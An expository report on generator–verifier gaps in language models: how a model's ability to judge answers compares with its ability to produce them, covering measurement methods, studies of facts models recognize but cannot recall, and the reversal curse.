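# Generator–Verifier Gaps: Does Recognizing a Correct Answer Count as Knowing It?

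## What a generator–verifier gap is and how it is measured

A generator–verifier gap is the amount by which a system does better at judging answers than at producing them. The generator proposes answers and the verifier judges them. The verifier may be the same system in a second role, another model, a computer program or a person. People often show such gaps. Someone who cannot recall the capital of Burkina Faso may still pick Ouagadougou from a list, and confirming with pencil and paper that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes much less time than finding those two factors from the product.

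The gap is useful in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a model that can tell its good answers from its bad ones can discard the bad ones. The gap also makes it hard to say what a model knows, since the model can pass or fail depending on whether it has to produce an answer or choose from those given.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. The question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The model's most likely answer was BMW, with a probability of 76%, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Yet when the researchers asked whether "Volvo Buses" was correct, the model gave "True" a probability of 98%.

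This doesn't show that the model knew the answer all along, because it also put 98% on "True" for "BMW Group", which is wrong, and 94% for plain "BMW". Most of the difficulties in measuring the gap appear in this one question.

### How a model produces an answer, and how to get a verdict from it

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, write the step as

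y_(k+1) ~ π(· | x, y_1, …, y_k),

which means that the next token comes from the distribution that the model π assigns after the prompt x and the k tokens already written. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. At temperature 0 the program always takes the likeliest token, and at temperature 1 it follows the model's probabilities as they stand. So a model has no single answer to a question. It has a distribution over answers, and every measure of what it can generate is a measure of that distribution.

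Candidate answers can be ranked by the probability the model assigns to them, which is the product of the probabilities of their tokens. This puts long answers at a disadvantage, because every extra token multiplies in another factor below one, so researchers often use the average log-probability per token instead. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that picking one program from many by this average did better than picking at random, while picking by the total could do slightly worse. Both scores mostly repeat the generator's own preferences, so researchers also ask the model directly whether an answer is correct.

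The best-known way to do so comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The prompt contains the question and a proposed answer, followed by the options (A) True and (B) False, and stops just before the model's choice. The researchers call the probability the model assigns to "(A)" P(True). It is a graded score and requires no sampling.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares a close variant of this method, which uses the probability of the label "Correct", with two others. In one, the model writes a justification and then gives a score from 1 to 10 or a verdict of correct or incorrect. In the other, it compares answers two at a time in a knockout tournament. The most common score out of 10 was 10 for every model plotted, and in the tournaments the models chose the first answer slightly too often, 56% of the time on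 average.

Majority voting selects an answer without asking the model to judge the answers. The program samples many answers, groups them by their final result and treats the most common result as correct. Shafayat and colleagues use this as their training signal.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations while the model processes a question and a candidate answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on labeled answers, mostly to questions the model could already answer, and used its output as the probability that the candidate is correct. This score never appears in the model's text, so someone has to train a probe to get it.

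For the Volvo question, three of these methods gave the following scores.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |

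The candidates here form eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Generation probability ranks the right answer higher in three pairs, P(True) in five, and the probe in all eight. Despite ranking every pair correctly, the probe would reject every candidate, including the right ones, if it were used as a yes/no judge with a cutoff of 0.5, because its highest score is only 0.465.

The methods also disagree with each other on a larger scale. Song and colleagues found correlations of only 0.18 to 0.39 between the verdicts that one seven-billion-parameter model gave on school mathematics when asked in three ways. A claim that "the model can verify" something is therefore incomplete without the method used.

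### Many attempts: pass@k and best-of-N

Since a model's answers vary, researchers usually take several. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen and colleagues, whose paper introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, estimate it by drawing n samples per problem (200 in their case), counting the c correct ones, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

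averaged over problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. With ten samples, two of them right, pass@5 comes to 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The more obvious shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5, gives 67%, and on average it errs on the low side.

If each sample independently has probability p of being correct, the probability that at least one of N samples is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) calls coverage. Even a poor generator can have high coverage: a model that is right 1% of the time reaches 63% after a hundred samples. Coverage doesn't measure whether anyone could identify the correct answer among those samples.

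Best-of-N tries to find a correct answer by sampling N answers and keeping the one that the verifier scores highest. Its accuracy can't exceed pass@N, which is the accuracy it would have with a verifier that never errs. A version of Codex solved 37.7% of a set of programming problems with one sample each. With 100 samples per problem, choosing the one with the highest average log-probability solved 44.5% of the problems, while at least one sample passed the tests for 77.5%.

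Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, studied verifiers between useless and perfect by deliberately adding errors to a perfect one's verdicts. A one-billion-parameter model answered 512 school mathematics problems 32 times each, and 20.9% of the answers were right. Hou then selected answers from this fixed pool in four ways: with a perfect grader, with the same grader after randomly flipping some of its verdicts, with a check of only the answer's format, and with a majority vote.

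| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy | Gain over one sample | Shortfall from pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect grader | 77.2% | 56.3 | 0 |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% | 32.2 | 24.1 |
| Majority vote | 45.5% | 24.6 | 31.7 |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% | 7.8 | 48.5 |
| Format check only | 21.3% | 0.4 | 55.9 |
| 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% | 0.2 | 56.1 |

The last two columns always add up to 56.3 points, and researchers have given both nearly the same name. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses "gap" for the shortfall, which is pass@K minus the success rate of the selected answer. A large gap in this sense reflects poorly on the verifier, and the aim is to close it. Song and colleagues use the term for the gain over the unaided generator, so a larger gap is better. Anyone comparing papers has to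 check which meaning each one uses. From here on, this report uses "gap" to mean the gain.

### The gap as a gain from filtering

The generator–verifier gap was measured before it had that name. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) called it the generator-discriminator gap, a name it credits to Alex Gray, and measured it as the difference between a model's average answer and its best-of-2 answer, as chosen by a model trained to spot flawed answers. The paper preferred best-of-N to the accuracy of the verdicts because a judge can look accurate merely by telling hard questions from easy ones, whereas best-of-N tests whether it can tell apart answers to the same question.

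Song and colleagues put the idea in general form. Let f be the generator and g the verifier, and let u(x, y) be the true quality of answer y to question x: in the simple case, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. J(f) is the average of u over questions and over f's answers, which is to say f's accuracy. The verifier cannot see u, and gives each answer its own score, û_g(x, y). A function w turns scores into weights, and the weights reshape the generator's distribution:

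f[w(û_g)](y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(û_g(x, y)).

Answers that the verifier likes become more common and the others rarer. If w is 1 for accepted answers and 0 for rejected ones, this amounts to throwing the rejected ones away. The gap is the change in accuracy:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

When f and g are the same model, the gap measures how much self-verification can improve the model's outputs. The gap can be negative, in which case filtering makes the outputs worse.

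Their example is a word problem. Weng earns $12 an hour babysitting and worked 50 minutes; how much did she earn? Of five sampled answers, three reach the correct figure, $10, by different routes. One treats 50 minutes as half an hour and gets $6, and one makes the same mistake and then adds a $2 bonus that isn't in the problem. The generator's accuracy is therefore 60%. The verifier accepts two of the three correct answers and rejects the third because of its first step. It also rejects the $6 answer but accepts the one with the bonus. Two of the three accepted answers are correct, so accuracy rises to 66.7%, a gap of 6.7 percentage points.

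How much a gain of six or seven points means depends on the generator's accuracy. A generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, and its few remaining errors are probably subtle. The relative gap corrects for this by dividing each question's gain by the room for improvement, then averaging over questions. Here the room for improvement is 40 points, so the relative gap is 6.7/40, or 16.7%.

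For yes/no verdicts on a single question, a little algebra shows what makes the gap positive. Suppose the generator is right with probability p, and the verifier accepts right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate e. The share of accepted answers that are right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)e),

which exceeds p exactly when t is greater than e. The babysitting verifier has t = 2/3 and e = 1/2, just enough to help. Drawing more samples does not rescue it, since with e above zero this share is the limit however long the sampling goes on.

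*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same subtraction to a whole dataset. Its "verifier gain" is the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the generator's accuracy. Computing it takes only one round of verdicts. Across 144 pairings of generator and verifier, it predicted the benefit of real resampling well, especially when the generator had up to ten attempts.

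Pooling the questions can make a verifier look better than it is, though. In Hou's experiment, about 70% of the answers accepted by the grader with 10% flipped verdicts would be right, because most of them come from questions the model usually answers correctly. Using that grader to choose one answer per question gave 53% correct. Pooled precision is better read as an upper bound, as Lu and colleagues describe it.

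### Offering answers from outside

All of these measures are based on a model's verdicts on answers that a generator has already produced. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) mostly supply the candidates themselves, a right answer and a plausible wrong one for each fact. They record how often the model accepts the right answers and how often it rejects the wrong ones. They then compare the average of these two rates, called balanced accuracy, with how often the model produces the right answer unaided. They liken this setup to a user consulting the model as a search engine, and contrast it with self-improvement, where the model generates the candidates itself.

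The two kinds of measure can part ways completely, because filtering cannot find an answer that was never sampled. Suppose a model gets a question wrong in every one of its samples, yet would accept the right answer and reject the wrong ones if someone showed them all to it. On that question balanced accuracy is perfect and the filtering gap is zero. "Volvo Buses" is close to such a case, saved only by the fact that the shorter "Volvo" did turn up. This goes some way to explaining how Song and colleagues could find almost no gap on trivia questions while Davidson and colleagues report clear gaps on facts. (The models and the facts differed as well.)

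Candidates also differ in how hard they are to judge. A model's own mistakes are answers it found plausible enough to generate. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that such samples lie near the model's boundary between valid and invalid answers, or that the model is overconfident about them. They found that models of every size could more easily sort valid from invalid samples when the samples came from smaller models. Judging outside candidates well therefore does not guarantee that a model can verify its own answers well.

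Different measures of the gap can disagree even when they are computed from the same verdicts. The babysitting verifier accepts 67% of the right answers and rejects 50% of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 58%. Subtracting the generator's 60% accuracy makes the verifier look slightly worse than the generator, but by Song and colleagues' definition it improves the generator by 6.7 points. This filtering gap is the relevant number for improving a model. It is nearly useless for testing whether a model can recognize a fact it fails to recall, because the interesting cases are those in which the generator never produces the fact.

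### Guessing, agreeing and easy alternatives

Accuracy has to be compared with what guessing would achieve. Flipping a coin gets about half of yes/no questions right, while guessing the final score of a basketball game almost never works, so 60% on the first task may be a worse performance than 30% on the second. Davidson and colleagues subtract the accuracy of the best strategy that ignores the content of the candidates. If a share α of the candidates is wrong, that accuracy is the larger of α and 1 − α. A verifier must therefore beat 50% when there are equal numbers of right and wrong candidates, and 90% when one candidate in ten is wrong.

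When asked for the scores of NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4, an OpenAI model, produced the right score 50% of the time. As a verifier, it accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two rates, is 84%, apparently 34 points ahead of generation. But random guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%, so the model gained 34 of the 50 points available above chance, or 68%. On this comparable scale, its lead over generation is about 18 points, roughly half the original gap.

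Guessing can sometimes work for generation too. Kadavath and colleagues give an example they credit to Owain Evans. If a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks an integer from that range at random, it will be right about three times in four.

A verifier that accepts every answer will accept all the right ones, but its filtering gap is zero because it filters nothing out. Its raw accuracy still equals the generator's, so if the generator is right 95% of the time, the verifier is 95% accurate. For similar reasons, Lu and colleagues warn that accuracy alone gives an incomplete picture of a verifier. In the Volvo case, the 98% for the right answer would have looked like firm recognition if nobody had also tested "BMW Group".

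The difficulty of the wrong candidates matters as much as their number. Davidson and colleagues remark that rejecting "Banana" as the capital of France is much easier than rejecting "London". Gekhman and colleagues therefore take many of their wrong candidates from the model's own answers. If they had compared only "Volvo" with "BMW engines", every scoring method would have ranked the right answer first, and the differences in the table above would have disappeared. A reported gap on factual questions means little without a description of the wrong answers.

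### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

Davidson and colleagues also point out that people speak of "the" gap in settings with little in common, and they separate three.

A factual gap is the difference between recalling a stored fact and recognizing it. Both abilities depend on whether and how often the fact appeared in the training data, and both are easy to score. A computational gap arises when checking a solution takes less work than finding one, as with a Sudoku grid or the factors of 8,633. This gap is also easy to score, but no particular training document contains the answer, and a system can confirm a solution it never stored. An aesthetic gap is the difference between appreciating good work and making it. Many readers can tell that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant but could not write a line of it, and models can rate a stronger model's text above their own without being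 able to match it. Aesthetic quality has no answer key, so any measurement of this gap depends on whose ratings are used.

The distinction between the factual and the computational matters most for judging what a model knows, but it is not sharp. Davidson and colleagues keep to facts that take a single step to retrieve, because questions with more steps mix memory with reasoning. Even a single-step question can leave room for inference. The question about the B58 contains the word "Volvo", so a system with no record of who built the bus might still infer that "Volvo Buses" is a likely answer.

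## Facts that models recognize but cannot recall

Researchers cannot tell from a model's answers alone whether it has stored a fact or is inferring it from the wording of the question. They have therefore examined the model's activations, prompted it with the kind of text in which the fact probably first appeared in its training, and taught it invented facts that it could not have inferred.

### Right answers missing from 1,000 samples

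Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge in a way that doesn't depend on any single answer. For each question there is a set A of correct answers in their various wordings and a set W of plausible wrong ones. A scoring method S gives every answer a number. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to S, is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

K = (number of pairs (a, w) with S(a) > S(w)) / (|A| × |W|).

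For the eight pairs in the Volvo question, K is 3/8 using generation probability and 8/8 using the probe. So a model can count as knowing a fact under one method but not under another. A model has "hidden knowledge" when a method that reads its internals gives a higher average K than every method limited to its output probabilities.

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked whom a person married, who wrote a book, which company made a product or which label represented a musician. Each question has one right answer but too many possible answers for guessing to work well. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 1, had another model grade them, and added the right answer if it was missing, which happened for 64% of the questions.

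The probe gave a higher average K than any output-based score for all three models on all four topics. Its average relative lead over the best of these scores was 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. A rise in K from 0.5 to 0.7, for example, would be a 40% lead. P(True) was always the best output-based score, so ranking answers by asking the models about them also worked better than ranking them by generation probability.

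On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one although that answer never appeared in the samples. The paper also gives a stricter figure of 7.2%, which excludes questions where the model sampled a correct answer in other wording or gave the reference answer a generation probability of 1% or more. The wording exclusion probably explains most of the difference, because an answer with a probability of 1% would be missing from 1,000 samples only about once in 23,000 tries. The Volvo question is excluded for its wording, since the model did sample "Volvo".

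Luck can't explain many of these cases. On the marriage questions, the probe had to rank the right name above about 200 others on average. Still, those 7.2% make up only about an eighth of the questions on which every sample was wrong. On most of the others, the probe scored a wrong answer highest even when the right one was among the candidates.

The researchers also used the scores to choose one answer per question. Averaged over the three models, the results were as follows.

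| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One sample at random | 13.3% |
| Likeliest token at each step (temperature 0) | 21.2% |
| Sample with the highest generation probability | 22.3% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the right answer added if missing | 32.0% |
| Perfect judge choosing among the samples | 44.3% |

Adding the missing answers raised the probe's accuracy by 8.3 points, which is how much accuracy was lost because the models couldn't recall them. The probe also missed many right answers that the models did produce. As the last row shows, the models produced a right answer at least once for 44.3% of the questions, but the probe picked one out for only 23.7%. The researchers suggest that some of those right answers were guesses, in which case there was no stored fact for the probe to find.

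### Does the probe read the model's knowledge or add its own?

A probe learns from labeled examples, so in principle it could learn the facts themselves, and its results would then reflect what the researchers taught it rather than what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues took several steps to prevent this. They used a linear probe, which computes only a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability. They trained it on 2,000 questions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and tested it on different ones. For questions about marriages, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or vice versa. Training on half as many questions gave almost the same performance, as one would expect if the probe was learning to read a signal in the activations rather than collecting facts.

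A probe that had only learned to prefer likely answers couldn't have produced the 7.2%, because it would give a very low rank to any answer the model never samples. The training examples could have taught the probe this shortcut, since the right answers were the model's own temperature-0 answers and the wrong ones were sampled at temperature 2, which makes unlikely answers much more common.

Plausibility is harder to rule out as an explanation. The probe may have learned to match buses with bus makers, or that married people often come from the same country. The model's activations could support such judgments without containing the fact itself. Questions with very many possible answers reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. A stronger test would run the same probe on a model that had not been trained on the facts. If the probe still ranked the right answers highest, it would be detecting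 plausibility.

The comparison also favors the probe in one respect. The probe had 4,000 labeled answers to learn from, whereas P(True) came from a prompt with no training at all. By the paper's own definition, hidden knowledge requires the internal method to beat every possible output-based method, and the researchers tried three. Training the models to give better verdicts might close part of the 40% gap. So the experiment gives good evidence that the activations contain information that helps to identify right answers, and that the models' untrained verdicts express only some of it. It gives weaker evidence that no better question could get the rest out. (Whether having such information amounts to knowing the answer is a separate matter, for a later section.)

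### Facts that come back with their context

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) looked for stored facts without looking inside the models, so they could test commercial models whose internals are secret. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and wrote ten questions about each.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave the model the Wikipedia passage up to the word before the answer, typically about 100 words, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as "encoded" if the model was right more than half the time on either task. They counted it as "known" only if the model could also answer four questions without the passage, two asking for the club and two asking for the band, and was right more than half the time on every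 one.

The researchers tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI with and without "thinking" (writing out intermediate text before answering). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models at the time, had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts (the paper's results section gives 26–34%). With thinking, they still failed to recall 11–12%.

Larger models improved mostly by encoding more facts. Among Google's small open Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Over the same range, the share encoded but not recalled grew to a peak of 40% without thinking. Rare facts followed a similar pattern in the frontier models. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It recalled 84.6%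 of the encoded facts from the most visited pages and 63.3% of those from the least visited.

The gap between "encoded" and "known" is partly due to how the terms are defined. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two easy tests, but as known only if it passes all four hard ones. A model that can name the club but not the band therefore counts as failing to recall the fact. On questions in the original direction alone, GPT-5 missed 17% of the facts it had encoded. That figure is a better guide to how it would do on ordinary questions.

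A 100-word passage may also help a model infer an answer it never stored. The researchers tried to prevent this by choosing hard-to-guess answers and not allowing thinking on the encoding test. Even so, 95–98% is better read as the share of facts the models can supply when given plenty of context than as a direct measure of what they have stored.

### The reversal curse

Requiring both directions matters because models often learn a fact in only one. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in a 2024 paper. A model trained on "A is B" often fails when given B and asked for A. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models did worse in reverse.

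The models no longer did worse on the reversed questions when they only had to choose the right answer from four options. Nine of the 13 did better on the reversed questions, and the other four did about equally well in both directions. The researchers conclude that the models have learned the connection both ways and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

The multiple-choice result doesn't quite establish that. Once "Oasis" is among the options, a model can start from Oasis and arrive at the Boardwalk, which is the direction it learned. It could do the same for the other three bands and choose the one that fits. It would need only a one-way connection, because the options supply the starting point that the question left out. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Lin and colleagues similarly found that models could use a fact in reverse when a multiple-choice question contained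 both halves of it, but only if the training text had put the name before the description.

On either reading, the model has stored the fact and can use it to recognize the answer. The two readings differ on why recall fails. If the model has learned the connection in both directions, a better prompt might be enough for it to recall the name. If it has learned only one direction, something has to propose "Oasis" before the model can use the stored fact.

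### Recognition comes first and lasts longer

All these experiments use facts from training data that nobody outside the companies can fully inspect. Davidson and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote each fact in ten differently worded sentences and trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on them. The training data contained only statements. The researchers then asked the models to name the cure, asked whether Hoibalbali was the cure, and asked the same yes-or-no question about wrong answers.

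All eight models could verify the facts before they could produce them. For part of training, verification was well above chance while generation was still near zero. The gap usually closed with more training, although it never did for Phi-4 Mini, one of the smallest models. The training loss, which measures how well a model predicts the training text, fell steadily throughout and did not indicate when the gap opened or closed.

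This is the clearest evidence that recognition can come from memory alone. The models wrote out reasoning before each verdict, but no reasoning could reveal what cures an invented disease, so a correct verdict had to draw on the training sentences. When the researchers offered Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria, the models rejected it about as reliably as they had before the training, so they were not simply accepting a familiar name.

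Davidson and colleagues then trained the same models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to generate the invented facts fell sharply. Their ability to verify those facts declined more slowly and leveled off at a much higher level, especially in the larger models and in those that had trained longer on the invented facts. A model may therefore still partly retain a fact that it can no longer produce.

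The experiment added facts to finished models in short, plain sentences. To see whether the same pattern holds for facts learned in ordinary training, the researchers tested models from OpenAI's GPT 5.4 family and Google's Gemini 3 family on S&P 500 closing values, NBA scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They assumed that the web covers the stock index most and the lottery least, and recent years more than earlier ones. The models could neither produce nor verify the facts that probably had the least coverage. They could verify but not produce facts with somewhat more coverage, and they could do both for facts with the most coverage.

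Averages over all three kinds of facts don't show this middle stage. GPT 5.4 produced the right answer 45% of the time and had a balanced accuracy of 73% as a verifier. After correcting for guessing, its verification score is 46%, nearly the same as its generation score. The largest Gemini model scored 65% for generation and 66% for verification after the same correction. The evidence that these models recognize more than they can recall therefore comes from facts with moderate coverage, such as older basketball scores.

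In the paper's example, Alice and Bob disagree about the final score of an NBA game from 2013, and Alice is right. If they ask GPT 5.4 for the score, it gives the correct one half the time. If they ask whether each of their scores is correct, the rates for games from that period give these odds:

| Verdict | Probability |
|---|---|
| Accepts only Alice's score | 70.4% |
| Accepts only Bob's score | 2.4% |
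| Accepts both | 9.6% |
| Accepts neither | 17.6% |

When the model accepts exactly one of the two scores, that score is the right one about 97% of the time. The researchers calculated these odds by multiplying the model's accuracy on right scores (80%) and wrong ones (88%), which assumes that its errors on the two scores are unrelated. If the model tends to accept any claim about certain games, it will accept both scores more often than the table suggests. But the main advantage is real, because Alice has supplied the answer and the model only has to recognize it.

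### Accepting the old answer along with the new

A weakness of recognition is that models can keep accepting an old answer after a fact changes. Davidson and colleagues rewrote all the training sentences for an invented fact to give a different answer, then continued training. The models soon began producing the new answer instead of the old one, but when asked about each separately, they accepted both as correct. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state.

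The new sentences did not deny the old answer, so they gave the models no training signal to reject it. Real text often lacks such denials too. For example, an article about a company's new chief executive may not mention that the previous one no longer holds the job.

To look for the same effect in commercial models, the researchers used the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly chart of popular songs in the United States. They asked, for example, whether a song was number five in a certain week when it had held that place a week earlier or later. The models wrongly accepted such songs more often than other songs from the top ten. The effect was strongest for neighboring weeks and weakened as the gap approached five weeks.

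The song results are harder to interpret than the experiment with invented facts, which is stronger evidence that models keep accepting an answer after a newer one has replaced it. GPT 5.4 confused the right song with earlier ones more than with later ones, as it would if it still accepted outdated answers. Gemini 3 Flash made both mistakes about equally often. A song that reaches number five next week isn't an outdated answer for this week, so Gemini's errors look more like uncertainty about dates.

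This also limits what we can infer about recognition from a "yes". The model may have learned to connect the candidate with the question without having settled on it as the answer.

### Why models recognize facts before they can recall them

Psychologists have studied the difference between recall and recognition in people for decades, and Davidson and colleagues cite theories in which the two rely on related but partly separate processes. Calderon and colleagues also draw a parallel with the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which people are sure they know a word but can't produce it, and thinking of related things often helps. Another parallel they draw is with what psychologists call the feeling of knowing, in which people who can't recall an answer often predict that they would recognize it. They suggest that the same difficulty may arise in any system that stores information under one set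 of conditions and retrieves it under another, though they don't claim that language models work like human memory.

The gap in language models also has a simpler explanation. To produce an answer, a model has to choose the right token at every step from a vocabulary of many thousands, and it usually can't recover from an early mistake. Once it has written "BMW", it is unlikely to arrive at "Volvo Buses". To judge an answer, it only has to choose once between two tokens, with the full answer already in the prompt. Davidson and colleagues also argue from learning theory that learning a boundary between right and wrong answers is generally easier than learning the whole distribution of answers.

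Much of the evidence could be explained if the model stores each fact as a single connection that is stronger for some facts than for others. A weak connection might be enough for the model to answer a yes/no question correctly but not to rank the right answer above all its rivals. Recognition would then appear before recall as training strengthens the connection, and recall would be lost first if later training weakens it. Rare facts would also be harder to recall than common ones, even when the model has stored both, because their connections would be weaker.

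Explaining the updated facts requires one more assumption, that answers compete in generation but the model judges each one separately in verification. When the new answer gets most of the probability, the old one disappears from the output, but the connections to both can still be strong enough for a "yes" in verification. This may also be why Gemma gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a 98% chance of being correct. On this account, recognition and recall draw on the same memory but test it differently. The experiments don't rule out separate mechanisms, because none of them traced how the models reach their verdicts.

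### Why filtering trivia answers gained almost nothing

Song and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They tested 21 models on 3,610 items from Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into Google. Each model answered every question 128 times, labeled its own answers correct or incorrect, and kept those with the best scores. The models' accuracy ranged from 6% to 46%, and filtering changed it by −2.3 to +0.8 percentage points. The researchers concluded that a model can answer such a question only if it has learned the fact, and that verification then adds little.

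Davidson and colleagues reply that the models may have seen these facts often enough for the gap to close. That explanation fits such low accuracies only if the models learned some facts thoroughly and others hardly at all, with very few in between. This is possible, but neither study tested it.

The source of the candidate answers is a better explanation, since Song and colleagues' models judged only their own. Gekhman and colleagues tested the same models on the same questions with and without adding correct answers that the models had failed to produce. When the probe chose among the models' own samples, it beat picking the most likely sample by only 1.4 points. Adding the missing correct answers raised the probe's accuracy by a further 8.3 points.

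The quality of the verdicts probably matters too. Song and colleagues measure the gap against the average sample. By that measure, filtering with Gekhman and colleagues' probe gained about 10 points (23.7% against 13.3%), but taking the likeliest sample would have gained 9 of those points without any verifier. The one-word verdicts in Song and colleagues' experiment gained less than 9 points. Their models had not been trained to follow instructions and were sampled at a lower temperature, which leaves fewer unlikely answers to remove.

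Most of the conflict disappears if we separate the two questions. Song and colleagues have good evidence that these models could not improve their trivia answers by filtering them with a one-word verdict, but this doesn't show that the models would fail to recognize right answers supplied by someone else. Giving the same models the reference answers to Natural Questions, along with plausible wrong ones, would test this directly.

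### Does thinking help a model remember?

The studies also appear to disagree about whether a model can recall more by thinking longer. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models designed to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall directly. It helped most where recall was weakest. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on questions in the original direction, which almost removed the difference between them. But Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning made practically no difference to recall. GPT 5.4 produced 45% of the right answers at both low and medium effort, and the largest Gemini model went from 65% to 64%.

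Calderon and colleagues compared thinking with no thinking, while Davidson and colleagues compared a little thinking with somewhat more. Both results can hold if the first stretch of thinking produces most of the effect.

Some evidence suggests that extra computation helps models recall facts, even when the added text is meaningless. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with no reasoning to 26.2% with the repeated sentence on one set of factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the gain came partly from the extra computation and not just from switching into reasoning mode. On the first set, the benefit grew until the text reached about 2,000 tokens and then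 declined.

Real reasoning helped more than filler, apparently because it supplied cues. The researchers collected the related facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning and removed any statement that gave away the answer. The model recovered most of the benefit when it was given this short list with reasoning turned off. People search for a forgotten name in a similar way, by thinking of things connected with it. But the model was more likely to give a false answer when it had made up some of the related facts.

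These results suggest that thinking about a simple fact mainly helps models retrieve it rather than deduce it, since the filler contained nothing to deduce from. Calderon and colleagues' results also support this, since thinking recovered at most 20% of the facts that the models had not encoded. Those cases may be inferences or lucky guesses, or the test may have failed to detect that the model had encoded the fact.

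The choice of facts may explain the rest of the disagreement. A writer or a band has many associated facts that could serve as cues, but a lottery draw has hardly any. Models may also use their thinking time poorly. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that, by default, reasoning models don't recall facts as well as they could on two sets of trivia questions, and that further training can improve their recall. Testing the same facts with thinking off, low and medium would show how much each explanation contributes.

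More effort changed the verdicts in Davidson and colleagues' tests, but not always for the better. GPT 5.4 mini, a smaller version of the model, accepted 71% of the true statements at low effort and 91% at medium effort, but its rejection of false ones fell from 54% to 43%. Much of the apparent improvement in recognition therefore came from accepting more statements overall, whether true or false.

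## Why checking can be easier than solving, and when it is not

People who say verification is easier than generation are usually thinking of puzzles such as sudoku, where checking an answer takes computation rather than memory. They often cite the open question in computer science of whether P equals NP as support.

### P and NP

Suppose a host is choosing among four possible guests, Ana, Ben, Chen and Dana, and has six rules:

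1. Ana or Ben comes, or both.
2. Ana and Chen don't both come.
3. If Ben comes, Chen comes too.
4. Chen or Dana comes, or both.
5. Ana and Dana don't both come.
6. Ben, Chen and Dana don't all come.

The host can check a proposed guest list by comparing it with each rule. Finding a list that satisfies every rule is possible by trying all 16 lists, of which only "Ben and Chen" works. A little reasoning is faster here, but nobody knows a method that is fast for every large puzzle of this kind. With 100 guests there are about 10^30 possible lists, but checking one still takes a single pass through the rules. Computer scientists call such puzzles satisfiability problems, or 3-SAT when each rule involves at most three guests.

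P is the class of yes/no problems that some program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which every "yes" has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. "Is there a guest list that obeys the rules?" belongs to NP because the list is the evidence.

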